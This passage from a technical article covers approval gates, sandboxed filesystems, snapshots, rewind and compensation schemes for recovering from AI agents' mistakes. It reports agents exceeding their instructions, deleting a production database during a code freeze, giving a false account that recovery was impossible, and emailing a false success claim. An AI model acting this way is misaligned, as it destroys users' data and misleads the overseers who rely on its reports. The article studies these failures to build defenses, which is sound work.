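Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, apply this to agents. An approval protects an action, they argue, only if the agent can't produce the approval itself and if the approval covers exactly the action that then runs. Their design, like Kodathala's earlier gateway, runs on a machine that the agent can't reach. It works in four steps:

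1. The gateway turns the agent's call into a complete description in a fixed format, stores it and computes its digest.
2. It builds the approval card from that description. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
3. The user's phone signs the digest.
4. The gateway runs the stored call, once, and ignores any later version.

The signed digest is also good repair information because anyone with the user's public key can check that the user's device approved this call and no other. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten agent runtimes, the software that runs agents, and found none whose approval records an outsider could verify this way. In eight of the runtimes, they could test whether what ran could differ from what the person had approved, and in four it could.

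Fifteen language models acted as approvers in a test of how much the card matters. They caught 30% of attacks when shown the agent's own account of an action and 98% when shown the gateway's card, though with the card they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled an attack. No people took part, so these figures don't show how well a tired developer would do. Moving the approval to a second device gave no measurable improvement over a trustworthy card on the same machine, and a simulated human approver still gave in to a flood of requests about half the time.

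The name "effect" is slightly misleading here, because the card describes only the call and its arguments. For move 2, it would correctly show that report 2 will go to "archive", but not that report 1 is there now. For actions whose result depends on the state of the environment, the harness has to work out the effect first, for instance with a trial run, and tie the approval to that result.

### Path rules that grow during the work

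YoloFS prompts the user to confirm accesses that can't be undone, such as reading a login key. Ordinary changes go through without a prompt because the user can still discard them.

Each path has one of five rules:

| Rule | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Permitted | Permitted |
| Write-ask | Permitted | Asks |
| Read-only | Permitted | Denied |
| Ask | Asks | Asks |
| Deny | Denied | Denied |

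A file without its own rule takes the rule of the nearest folder above it, so the user can set "ask" for the home folder and "allow" for the project, then add other rules as needed. When a program opens a file under "ask", the kernel pauses the program and shows the user its name, the file path and the operation. The user can decide for that access only or set a rule for future ones. If the user doesn't answer, YoloFS denies the access. The agent can't change the rules or answer its own requests. The journal records each decision next to the file changes for anyone who investigates later.

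Container sandboxes are less flexible because what the agent can see is usually fixed at startup. A user who forgot to include a folder has to reconfigure the sandbox and rerun the failed work.

Zhong and colleagues also used their 112 harmless tasks to measure how often each harness interrupts the user. The tasks involved files inside the project, outside it, or behind a symbolic link. An automated driver stood in for the user, always giving permission and, where possible, choosing not to be asked again.

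| Configuration | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code alone | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

Most of the reduction in prompts came from work inside the project, where YoloFS never prompted and Claude Code alone prompted 0.8 times per task. Outside the project, the rates were close, at 0.9 for YoloFS and 1.1 for Claude Code. Codex also had a rate of 0.4, but it gives less protection because it lets the agent write directly to the real project files. The test used a version of Claude Code from before auto mode became the default. A program approved every prompt, so the test couldn't measure whether people would answer the remaining prompts better.

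If the reports folder were set to "allow", YoloFS would not prompt Jon about any of the 120 moves, so he would have to catch the loss in the review before the commit.

### Fewer prompts or asking by default

The best argument for asking by default is that nobody has to foresee the danger. A gate that requires confirmation for anything unfamiliar still works when the tool is new, its label is missing and its author assumed that someone else would check, which Yao and colleagues found to be common. Asking every time also blocked the most overreach in Yan's experiment, where participants answered 18 plain-language questions over a couple of minutes. Anthropic's testers, who did far worse, were judging shell commands in the middle of other work. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but they suggest that people can be useful approvers when the questions are few and clear.

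But each extra prompt seems to make the others less effective. In Anthropic's figures, people stopped 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 prompts. If fewer prompts kept people at the early rate, a gate that asked about only 30% of dangerous commands would stop about as many, because 30% of 17% is about 5%. This assumes that the number of prompts causes the decline, but part of it may come from tiredness or from the kind of person who works in long sessions. Even at the early rate, people let through about five out of six dangerous commands, so human confirmation is too weak to be the only protection for data that exists in one copy.

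Classifiers do better in Anthropic's tests, but the version described in the earlier article still missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly labelled the action as approved by the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

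Sorting actions by whether the team can undo them makes more sense than sorting them by how alarming the command looks. The agent can change files in a staging area without a prompt, with one review covering all the changes. Purges and snapshot deletions need no prompt either if the agent's account lacks permission for them. The team can then reserve prompts for actions such as sending the email or dropping a table. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a prompt should show whether the user can reverse the action and how. For the 120 rows, it might show that the database will keep them for 30 days, or that no copy exists.

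This sorting requires someone to know which actions are reversible. The harness usually has no way to determine this for a tool from an unfamiliar server, and the tool's label may be missing or wrong. For such tools, the default should still be to ask for confirmation, at least until someone has read what the tool does and written a rule for it.

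## Diagnosing, restoring and retrying from preserved state

When prevention fails, the team has to repair the damage from the copies and logs it has kept. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) divides such a repair into three steps: rewind, repair and replay. An administrator returns the system to a state from before the damage, fixes what went wrong, and then redoes the work that people did in the meantime. Restoring an ordinary backup covers only the first step and loses that later work.

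Before any of this, someone has to notice the fault and find out where it began.

### Finding the first bad step

Suppose the harness in the running example takes a snapshot of the reports folder after every tool call, and the team keeps the snapshots and the command log for a month. On day 21, a colleague opens "archive" and finds only one report.

To find out when the damage began, the administrator needs a property that held before the fault but not after it. Here, she can use checksums to count how many of the 120 reports still exist in the folder under any name:

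| Snapshot | Reports that still exist | "archive" |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the task | 120 | Doesn't exist |
| After the command to create the folder | 120 | Doesn't exist |
| After move 1 | 120 | A file, report 1 |
| After move 2 | 119 | A file, report 2 |
| After move 120 | 1 | A file, report 120 |

She can find the first loss without checking every snapshot. None of the lost reports comes back during the loop, so if a snapshot from the middle is complete, the first loss came after it, and otherwise it came before. Each check halves the number of possible steps, so seven checks are enough for the 121 steps (one folder creation and 120 moves), because 2^7 is 128. This shortcut is unreliable if the symptom comes and goes, as with a test that fails only sometimes.

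The search leads to move 2, the first step that destroyed anything, but the first mistake came earlier. The snapshots before and after the folder command are identical, which shows that the command failed to create the folder but not why. To find the cause, the administrator needs the error message in the log, which might show that the agent lacked permission.

### Choosing a restore point

The best restore point is usually the latest undamaged state, because it leaves the least work to redo. The snapshot after move 1 contains all 120 reports, but report 1 has the wrong name. The snapshot after the failed folder command is slightly better, because all the names are right and the agent had not yet done any work the team would want to keep.

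The administrator should check the storage system for restore points rather than rely on what the agent says about them. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's agent when it deleted his production database during a code freeze. Lemkin reported that the agent said it had destroyed all versions of the database, making a rollback impossible. In a post on X reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

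Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data "manually", which may only mean that he started the rollback himself. According to the same article, he thought the agent had either made up its answer or hadn't known about the recovery options.

Some journalists repeated the agent's claim as fact. Analytics India Magazine reported that the deletion was irreversible and cited the agent's logs as confirmation. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* also described the changes as impossible to roll back, but reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, had said the company had backups.

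Replit's documentation was a better guide to rollbacks than its agent. The Stack quotes a passage from it saying that a rollback also reverts database changes. But the passage refers to the "development environment" and Lemkin had lost production data, so only trying the rollback could settle whether it would restore his data.

A single incident can't show how often agents are wrong about recovery. But this error was dangerous because a user who believes the data is gone may never try to restore it. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite error, invented recovery steps, in other reports. SaaStr later recommended verifying backup and recovery procedures without relying on the AI. For the 120 reports, the administrator can restore the chosen snapshot to a spare folder and check that it contains all 120 before she changes the live folder.

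### When a restore destroys evidence

The passage The Stack quotes also says that a rollback discards everything after the checkpoint, including the AI conversation. Rolling back to recover a deleted database may therefore remove the record of how the agent came to delete it. Lemkin had already posted screenshots of the agent's admissions, so some evidence was safe.

Filesystems can have the same problem. Zhong and colleagues point out that rolling back ZFS, or the storage company NetApp's WAFL, discards everything after the restored snapshot, including evidence of what went wrong. If the administrator rolled back the reports folder this way, she would lose the later snapshots that show reports disappearing one after another.

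She would also lose two edits by Mara. On day 2, Mara updated a budget in the same folder. On day 5, Mara used a text search to find report 120, by then named "archive", and corrected a figure in it.

The administrator should therefore save the faulty state before rolling back. A new snapshot isn't enough if the rollback deletes it too. Brown and Patterson solved this problem on a NetApp storage server by taking a recovery snapshot of the current state, then copying the old state forward as the newest version. This preserved all the snapshots in between, and restoring the recovery snapshot would undo the rollback.

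On a mail server with 10,000 accounts, copying the old state forward took 590 seconds, while the storage server's own rollback took 8 seconds. Copying was slower because it handled each file separately, and Brown and Patterson expected a better storage interface to remove most of the difference. For 120 reports, the delay would hardly matter. Copying the faulty folder to another disk before the rollback would also work, but it would save only the final state, not the earlier snapshots.

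### How YoloFS keeps the abandoned branch

YoloFS lets an agent return to an earlier snapshot without deleting anything, which Zhong and colleagues call travel. YoloFS marks each snapshot in its journal, and when the agent travels, it adds another marker that names the destination. The changes between two markers form a segment.

In their example, the agent goes back once and then changes its mind:

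| Marker | Event | Segments in the current state | Next segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent takes a snapshot | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | It finds a mistake in segment 1 and travels to marker 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | It decides that going back was wrong and travels to marker 2 | 0 and 1 | 3 |
| 4 | It takes a final snapshot | 0, 1 and 3 | 4 |

Traveling to marker 2 restores the state just before the agent first went back, so segment 1 counts again and segment 2 no longer does.

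The command-line tool rebuilds a state by reading the markers backwards and jumping to the destination of each travel marker. Starting from marker 4, it includes segment 3 and reaches marker 3, a travel marker whose destination is marker 2. It jumps there, then includes segments 1 and 0. The journal still contains the skipped segment 2, so a user can review the abandoned changes and the agent can travel to them again.

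Discarding the session deletes this history, so anyone who wants to diagnose a bad session should copy the journal and stored files first.

### Redoing the later work

After restoring the reports, the administrator gives the agent permission to create the folder, changes the destination to "archive/" and has the agent run the moves again. She then has to restore Mara's two edits, which are both in the recovery snapshot.

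| Later edit | Copying back the saved file | Redoing what Mara meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Mara updates the budget | Works, because the repair didn't affect the budget | Works, but takes longer |
| Mara corrects a figure in "archive" | Brings back a file called "archive", where the folder now has to be | Corrects the figure in report 120, inside the folder |

The second edit is harder to identify. Mara changed the file, so its checksum matches none of the old reports. But the command log shows that report 120 was the last one given the name "archive", so the administrator can save Mara's version under its proper name inside the folder.

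The task also required the agent to delete the 120 database rows, but the agent did so too early. If the database still has the hidden rows, the administrator can check the new archive against them and then leave them deleted.

Brown and Patterson designed their system around the same difference between a saved result and the intention behind it. Rewind restores the stored data exactly as it was, which works even if nobody understands how the damage arose. Replay repeats the users' requests instead of copying back the later data, which would overwrite the repair. A program between the users and the mail server logs each request, such as "delete this message", before the server handles it. If the server has a faulty spam filter, the log still contains the mail that the filter wrongly rejected.

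A request can be repeated after a repair only if the names in it still refer to the same things. Mail programs often refer to messages by their position in a folder, which changes as other messages are added or removed, so Brown and Patterson gave every message a permanent identifier. Such an identifier would have linked Mara's correction to report 120, whatever the file was called at the time.

Replay can also contradict what people have already seen. Suppose the administrator installs a better spam filter during the repair, and it removes a message that someone has read. The system keeps a hash of what it originally showed each user and compares it with the new result. If something is missing or different, it puts an explanation in the user's mailbox. It can also cancel a later deletion that may have depended on the changed message and leave the decision to the user. If a request visibly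 failed the first time, the system doesn't repeat it, because the user has already reacted to the failure.

People keep working during a repair, so the system holds new mail until the replay finishes. Until then, users can read their mailboxes but can't change them.

The replay was slow. With 10,000 simulated users, it ran only about 1.3 times as fast as the original work, so repeating a full day at that load would take about 18 hours. Brown and Patterson attributed the slowness to the overhead of opening a new connection for each request. They measured speed and storage, but had not yet tested whether the system helped real administrators.

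Edits to ordinary files are harder to replay. A word processor saves Mara's correction as a new version of the file, but the filesystem has no record of what she intended. Unless the application keeps its own history of edits, the administrator may have to compare the versions or ask her.

### Restoring the agent's context as well

When the same agent retries a task, its context must match the restored files, or it may rely on changes that no longer exist. *AgentRewind* describes a framework that restores the context and files together. Each checkpoint contains the agent's context and the state of its workspace just before a model call.

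The agent gets two extra tools. The first lists up to 80 earlier checkpoints and summarises what happened after each. The second rewinds to one of them and requires the agent to write a summary of what it has learned and what else it might try, for use in its next attempt. The framework stops the current attempt, restores the context and files, and adds the new summary, along with any from earlier rewinds, to that context.

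The framework doesn't rerun the steps before the checkpoint, so an email sent during them won't go out twice. Each rewind starts a new log file that records where the new attempt branched off. The agent continues with only a summary of the failed attempt, but a person can still read the full record. The framework can restore only files in the workspace, so a rewind doesn't undo effects on remote services.

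One of the test tasks involved Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The agent had to repair the code that reads FITS files, a format for astronomical images, and then catalogue a set of images. Six of the files were deliberately malformed, and the agent had to leave them unchanged. The researchers tried three strategies with the model GPT-5.4 mini:

- **Continuing from the current state.** The agent repaired the library but ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six malformed files with valid images. It later made new malformed files, but their contents differed from the originals. It met nine of the ten requirements.
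- **Starting over after each failure.** Each restart brought back the original files but discarded the finished repairs. None of the 26 restarts met all the requirements, and the last one met eight.
- **Rewinding.** The agent made the same mistake with the catalogue program, then returned to the checkpoint just before it. The repairs and the original files were both intact, and the summary warned about the wrong mode. It chose the right one and met all ten requirements.

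The first strategy failed because, as with the 119 reports, what was left didn't contain enough information to recreate the old files.

### Results on MettleBench and Terminal-Bench

AgentRewind's developers tested it on MettleBench, 82 engineering tasks they adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has a hidden, ordered list of five to twelve requirements. When the agent submits its work, a program checks it against the list and describes the first requirement it fails. A run has no limit on time, steps or tokens, and ends when the agent meets every requirement or fails the same one five times in a row.

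The researchers ran each combination of model and strategy three times:

| Strategy | Tasks solved, GPT-5.4 | Tasks solved, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start over, with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a second model blocking unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

Starting over is the fairest comparison for AgentRewind, because it also undoes the damage and tells the agent what failed. AgentRewind beat it by about ten percentage points with GPT-5.4 and eight with the smaller model, though the eight-point difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Its advantage over the best alternative was small on short tasks and larger on longer ones. AgentRewind also did better than continuing when the researchers used GPT-5.4 with two other harnesses.

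In a separate test, the researchers took 50 runs in which an agent had continued until it failed five times at the same requirement, and made two identical copies of each. Both copies received a prompt to try a different approach, but only one could rewind. The agents that could rewind solved 15 of the 50 tasks (30%), while those that had to continue solved 4 (8%). This is stronger evidence than the overall scores that rewinding helps a stuck agent, because each pair started from the same files and context.

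The benchmark may favour AgentRewind, because the same researchers built both. A language model wrote the tasks and requirements under their instructions, and they reviewed the tasks but not every requirement by hand. They also selected for tasks where doing steps in the wrong order causes failure. In one, the agent must rescue colleagues' deleted work from a Git repository and also erase leaked passwords from its history. If it erases the passwords first, the clean-up permanently removes the deleted work. Every task can be solved without rewinding, but an agent that can rewind has an advantage when it makes such a mistake.

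AgentRewind's advantage was much smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks by other researchers. It solved 83.1%, compared with 78.7% for continuing and 70.8% for starting over. Its lead over continuing is about four tasks, which could be due to chance.

### Why half a rewind can be worse than none

The researchers also removed one part of AgentRewind at a time and ran the 82 tasks again with GPT-5.4:

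| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Restores the files but not the context | 65.9% |
| Never rewinds | 62.2% |
| Restores both but carries over no summary | 51.2% |
| Restores the context but not the files | 43.9% |

Two of the incomplete versions did worse than never rewinding. The researchers attribute the drops to leftover changes in the files and to repeated mistakes, but they don't explain why these versions did worse than an agent that simply continues. Continuing probably works better because it at least leaves the agent with an accurate record of what it has done.

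Restoring only the context removes that record. In the running example, the agent's context would return to the moment before the first move, when the folder contained 120 reports, but the folder would now hold one file called "archive". The agent might learn from the summary that something had gone wrong, but the summary wouldn't list every change. The agent would then plan its next steps around files that were no longer there.

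Without the summary, the restored context matches the files, but the agent has no record of the later failure or the evaluator's explanation of it, so it can't tell why it went back. The researchers also set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most likely output each time, so with the same context and files it will probably make the same choice again. An agent that continues instead of going back can still see its failed attempt and try something else.

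Restoring only the files did about as well as never rewinding. The agent's context still included its mistake, but it also described work that the rewind had removed.

In all these versions, the agent depended on an evaluator program to learn that its work had failed, and most real tasks have no such program. A list of changed files can sometimes serve instead, as it did for Claude Code in the YoloFS tests. The agent that moved the 120 reports had neither kind of feedback, so it would have had no reason to go back even with a checkpoint before every move.

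## Effects that no local record can reverse

After the administrator has restored the 120 reports, the false email is still in the team's inboxes. The log contains its text, recipients and time, so the team has all the information it needs to return the inboxes to their earlier state. But the harness can't write to those inboxes, and even if it could, deleting the email wouldn't make anyone who had read it forget it.

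A record can restore a value only if the system that keeps the record can also write the value back. Whether an effect can be reversed therefore depends on which system keeps the record. In the PocketOS deletion, the harness had no copy of the lost volume, but Railway controlled the storage and could restore it. DeltaBox can restore the memory of programs in its sandbox, while a harness that saves only files can't.

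### Five kinds of outside effect

| Effect | What can still be done | Whether diagnosis is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Message sent | Send a correction | Yes, if the log has the text and the recipients |
| Payment made | Ask for a refund | Usually, because both sides keep records |
| Secret read | Replace the secret | Partly; the log may show who read it, but not who has it now |
| Change in another organisation's system | Ask that organisation to reverse it, or call its service again | Only as far as the harness logged its requests and the replies, unless the other organisation shares its own log |
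| State of a running process | Restart the process from restored files | Often not, unless someone saves the memory before the restart |

Diagnosis needs only information, so it is often still possible when an effect can't be reversed. With running processes the opposite can happen, because restarting a faulty server may fix it in seconds but destroy the only evidence of what was wrong.

Secrets are hard to trace because they can leave in a changed form. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) describes an agent that investigates an outage by reading logs that contain an access key, summarising them, and preparing a message to the engineers on call. Each step looks routine, and a filter that searches the message for the exact key may miss it if the summary has encoded or reworded it. The Cordon system records which earlier results each new result came from, so it can connect the message to the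 logs. If the agent uses a model hosted by another company, the key leaves the team's machines as soon as the harness adds the logs to the context.

### What AgentRewind doesn't roll back

AgentRewind's checkpoints cover only the agent's context and the files in its workspace, so effects on remote services and on outside processes survive a rewind. But *AgentRewind* also lists gaps inside the workspace:

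| Item in the workspace | What happens in a rewind |
|---|---|
| Ordinary task files | Return to their earlier contents |
| `.env` files and other secrets | Stay as the agent left them |
| A `.git` folder in a subfolder | Returns to its earlier state, from a separate copy |
| A `.git` folder at the top of the workspace | Stays as the agent left it |
| Caches and build folders | AgentRewind deletes them |
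| Empty folders | Don't come back |
| File permissions | Only the permission to execute a file comes back |

Rewinding does not restore the top-level `.git` folder, so a mistake can return. Suppose an agent commits a bad change and then rewinds. The files return to the good version, but the latest commit still contains the bad change, so Git treats the good version as an uncommitted edit. If the agent then tells Git to discard uncommitted edits, the bad change comes back. This gap affected few of the benchmark tasks because only two of the 82 had a repository at the top of the workspace, but in ordinary programming work the repository is usually there.

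Suppose the agent in the running example creates the "archive" folder, deletes it by mistake while it is still empty, and rewinds to a checkpoint between the two steps. The restored context shows that the folder exists, but rewinding doesn't restore the empty folder itself, so the 120 moves would overwrite each other.

The gap in permissions comes from Git, which AgentRewind uses to store its snapshots. Chen and colleagues found the same gap when they compared ways of recovering from five kinds of failed agent step, with three trials of each. Resetting the files with Git and removing leftover files let the task resume in 12 of 15 trials, but failed in the three where the agent had changed file permissions. Cordon's own rollback succeeded in all 15.

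A rewind can also repeat an outside effect. If the agent sent an email after the checkpoint, the new attempt may send it again, because the restored context contains no record of the first email unless the agent mentioned it in its summary. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state between tasks, describes related work by Zheng and colleagues in which restoring a checkpoint could duplicate an effect or revive a permission that should have lapsed. Zheng and colleagues address this by recording irreversible effects and checking that record before replaying anything.

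### Sagas and a cancellation that fails

When nobody can reverse an effect, a new action may offset it, as a refund offsets a payment. This is called compensation. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem used it in a recovery method called the saga. A saga divides a long job into steps that each take effect immediately, and gives each step a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

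Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, use a holiday booking to explain the difficulties this causes for agents. Here is a smaller version with invented prices, in which the flight turns out to be sold out:

| Event | Bookings | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | $1,000 |
| Step 1: book a hotel for $300 | Hotel | $700 |
| Step 2: rent a car for $120 | Hotel, car | $580 |
| Step 3: book a flight, which fails | Hotel, car | $580 |
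| Compensate step 2: cancel the car, but the rental company refuses | Hotel, car | $580 |
| Compensate step 1: cancel the hotel, for a $40 fee | Car | $840 |

The traveller ends up with a car and no trip, and the account is $160 short. If the rental company had accepted the cancellation, the account would still be $40 short. Other people can also see the effects of a saga's steps before the saga finishes. Someone else may have found the hotel full and booked elsewhere, which compensation cannot undo.

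If the rental company's server had timed out instead of refusing, the agent wouldn't know whether the car was cancelled. It could safely retry the cancellation only if the server recognised repeated requests. Many services support this with an idempotency key, an identifier the client attaches to a request and reuses when it retries. Mohammadi and colleagues' system, Atomix, labels a failed compensation "unresolved" and reports it to the operator, who may have to telephone the rental company.

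According to *POLAR* (2026), a system called SagaLLM has a model generate the compensations when it constructs the workflow. *POLAR* objects that people can audit a rollback that uses them only after it has run. By then, a missing or wrong compensation may already have done harm.

### Correcting the false email

The compensation for the false email is a second email. The log lists the recipients, but it can't show whether any of them forwarded the message.

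The administrator should send the correction as soon as she discovers the loss, even if the repair isn't finished. A colleague who reads that the archive is complete has good reason to delete her own copies of the reports, and if the team has no snapshot, those copies may be the only ones left. The correction should ask everyone to keep any copies they have, but it can't restore those that colleagues have already deleted.

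### Holding messages back

It is better not to send the email until the task has succeeded. The simplest way is an outgoing queue with a cancellation period, in which the harness holds each message for, say, ten minutes and then sends it unless someone cancels. Like the retention period in soft deletion, this helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. The team took 21 days to notice, and few people would accept a mail delay that long.

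Cordon holds an agent's outgoing messages until a check passes, rather than for a fixed time. It stages the agent's file changes, puts the messages in an outbox, and checks both together before committing. If they pass, it applies the changes and releases the messages. Otherwise, it discards both. After a crash, it resends a message that may already have gone out only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed.

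Whether this would stop the false email depends on the check. The email looks harmless, and the agent has judged the task a success. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, Cordon blocked a cleanup command that would have deleted more files than the policy allowed. That rule might catch the 120 moves, but it might also block a successful archive, since moving the reports properly also removes 120 names from the old folder. The checksum comparison suggested for trial runs would be more precise.

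Atomix decides how to handle each action by its type. It runs reversible actions immediately and compensates for them if the task fails. It holds irreversible ones, such as emails, and gives the agent a placeholder reply that the message is in the queue. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should never have gone out, because the task then failed, timed out, relied on outdated data, didn't pass a check, or belonged to a plan that the agent abandoned:

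| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga compensation | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email tool wrongly classified | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails in a separate set that should have gone out. Two other designs let no invalid emails through once the researchers had set them up for the email tool, so holding the message matters more than the choice of system. The researchers built all the compared methods in a common test program, and production versions might behave differently. The last row of the table is the most useful warning, because the protection works only if someone classifies every tool correctly.

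Holding effects back has two further limits. If a task ends with both a payment and an email, Atomix releases them one after the other, so it may send an email about a payment that then fails. An agent may also need the real result, rather than a placeholder reply, before it can continue. Lyu and colleagues give the example of an agent debugging a live server cluster, which must apply a change and observe its effect before choosing the next step.

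### CoAgent's rule for unrecoverable calls

CoAgent, Lyu and colleagues' system for running several agents at once, puts the agents in a fixed order when they start. The final result should be the same as if they had run one after another in that order. CoAgent can usually undo a change made out of order, but it can't undo an email or a payment. So it refuses any call marked unrecoverable until all agents earlier in the order have committed, then tells the waiting agent it may proceed.

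Suppose three agents start together. The first needs 12 minutes, the second needs 5, and the third is ready to send an email after 2. CoAgent makes the third wait until minute 12. If the rest of its work depends on sending the email, it sits idle for ten minutes and loses most of the benefit of running in parallel. Running the agents one after another would still be slower, because the email could not go out before minute 19.

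On ten workloads with conflicting tasks, pairs of agents running together under CoAgent finished an average of 1.4 times as fast as when they ran one after the other. Lyu and colleagues didn't measure the wait for unrecoverable calls separately, so this average doesn't show how much the waiting rule slows the agents.

The rule also protects only against conflicts between agents. The agent that archived the 120 reports was working alone, with no other agent to wait for, so CoAgent would have let the false email go out immediately.

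### What the waiting costs

Chen and colleagues timed Cordon on 45 workflows, each of which included a risky action. When every request was approved, the average task took 31.35 seconds, 22.7% longer than the 25.55 seconds it took without Cordon. Excluding approval waits, tasks were 24.6% to 27.9% faster with Cordon than without it, depending on the approval policy. Cordon's own work took up more than a fifth of the remaining time, but the agents made fewer model calls, partly because Cordon ended some risky runs early. Ordinary tasks include fewer such runs, so a team is unlikely to see the same saving. Approval waits would also be much longer if the approver weren't immediately available.

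Mohammadi and colleagues measured the loss of concurrency more directly. Locking the whole workflow keeps agents from interfering with each other by letting only one proceed at a time. In a simulation with short planning pauses, four agents competing for the same order in an online shop waited 112 milliseconds on average under this lock. When the agents worked on different orders and had no reason to wait, they still waited 45 milliseconds, or 105 with eight agents. With a real model, the lock blocked the other agents for the whole of each model call, about 700 milliseconds.

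Atomix tracks progress separately for each order, file or other resource, and caused no measurable waiting in the same tests. However, an agent that hangs can still block any others that need the same resource until it times out.

### The 27 works with a rollback mechanism

Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works in June 2026 and found a rollback mechanism in only 27, or about 6%. The 435 works include benchmarks, other surveys and older research on human memory, most of which had no reason to offer rollback, so the figure doesn't measure the share of agents that can undo their actions.

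The researchers began with 97 works from recent surveys and closely related research, then added 338 in fifteen rounds of searching. Of those 338, 171 came from rounds aimed at topics they expected to be rare, such as rollback, deletion and permissions. These targeted rounds should have raised the count of rollback mechanisms, so the low count is fairly good evidence that research on agent memory has neglected them. But the searches may have missed relevant work that uses other terms, and the researchers describe the collection as a map of the field, not a census. They also kept no uniform list of the candidates they rejected in the early rounds. They assigned the labels in a single coding pass, and a blind check of 236 works found an agreement of 0.82 on the group of labels that includes rollback.

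The survey treats commitments to the outside world as separate from an agent's internal memory, but requires each one to be traceable to the record that authorised it. The count of 27 covers any rollback mechanism, so it doesn't show how many can deal with a sent email or a payment.

According to Ding and colleagues, none of the 27 reports how often recovery succeeds after state has been corrupted, or what resources it takes. Cordon's 15 trials are a small step towards such figures, as is a test by Mohammadi and colleagues, who made 30% of tool calls fail in simulated customer service tasks for a shop. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving duplicate or half-finished effects, and restoring a checkpoint and replaying completed 16. Saga compensation and the other methods completed at most two each. Even Atomix left something wrong in 13 tasks, though the failure rate was deliberately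 extreme.
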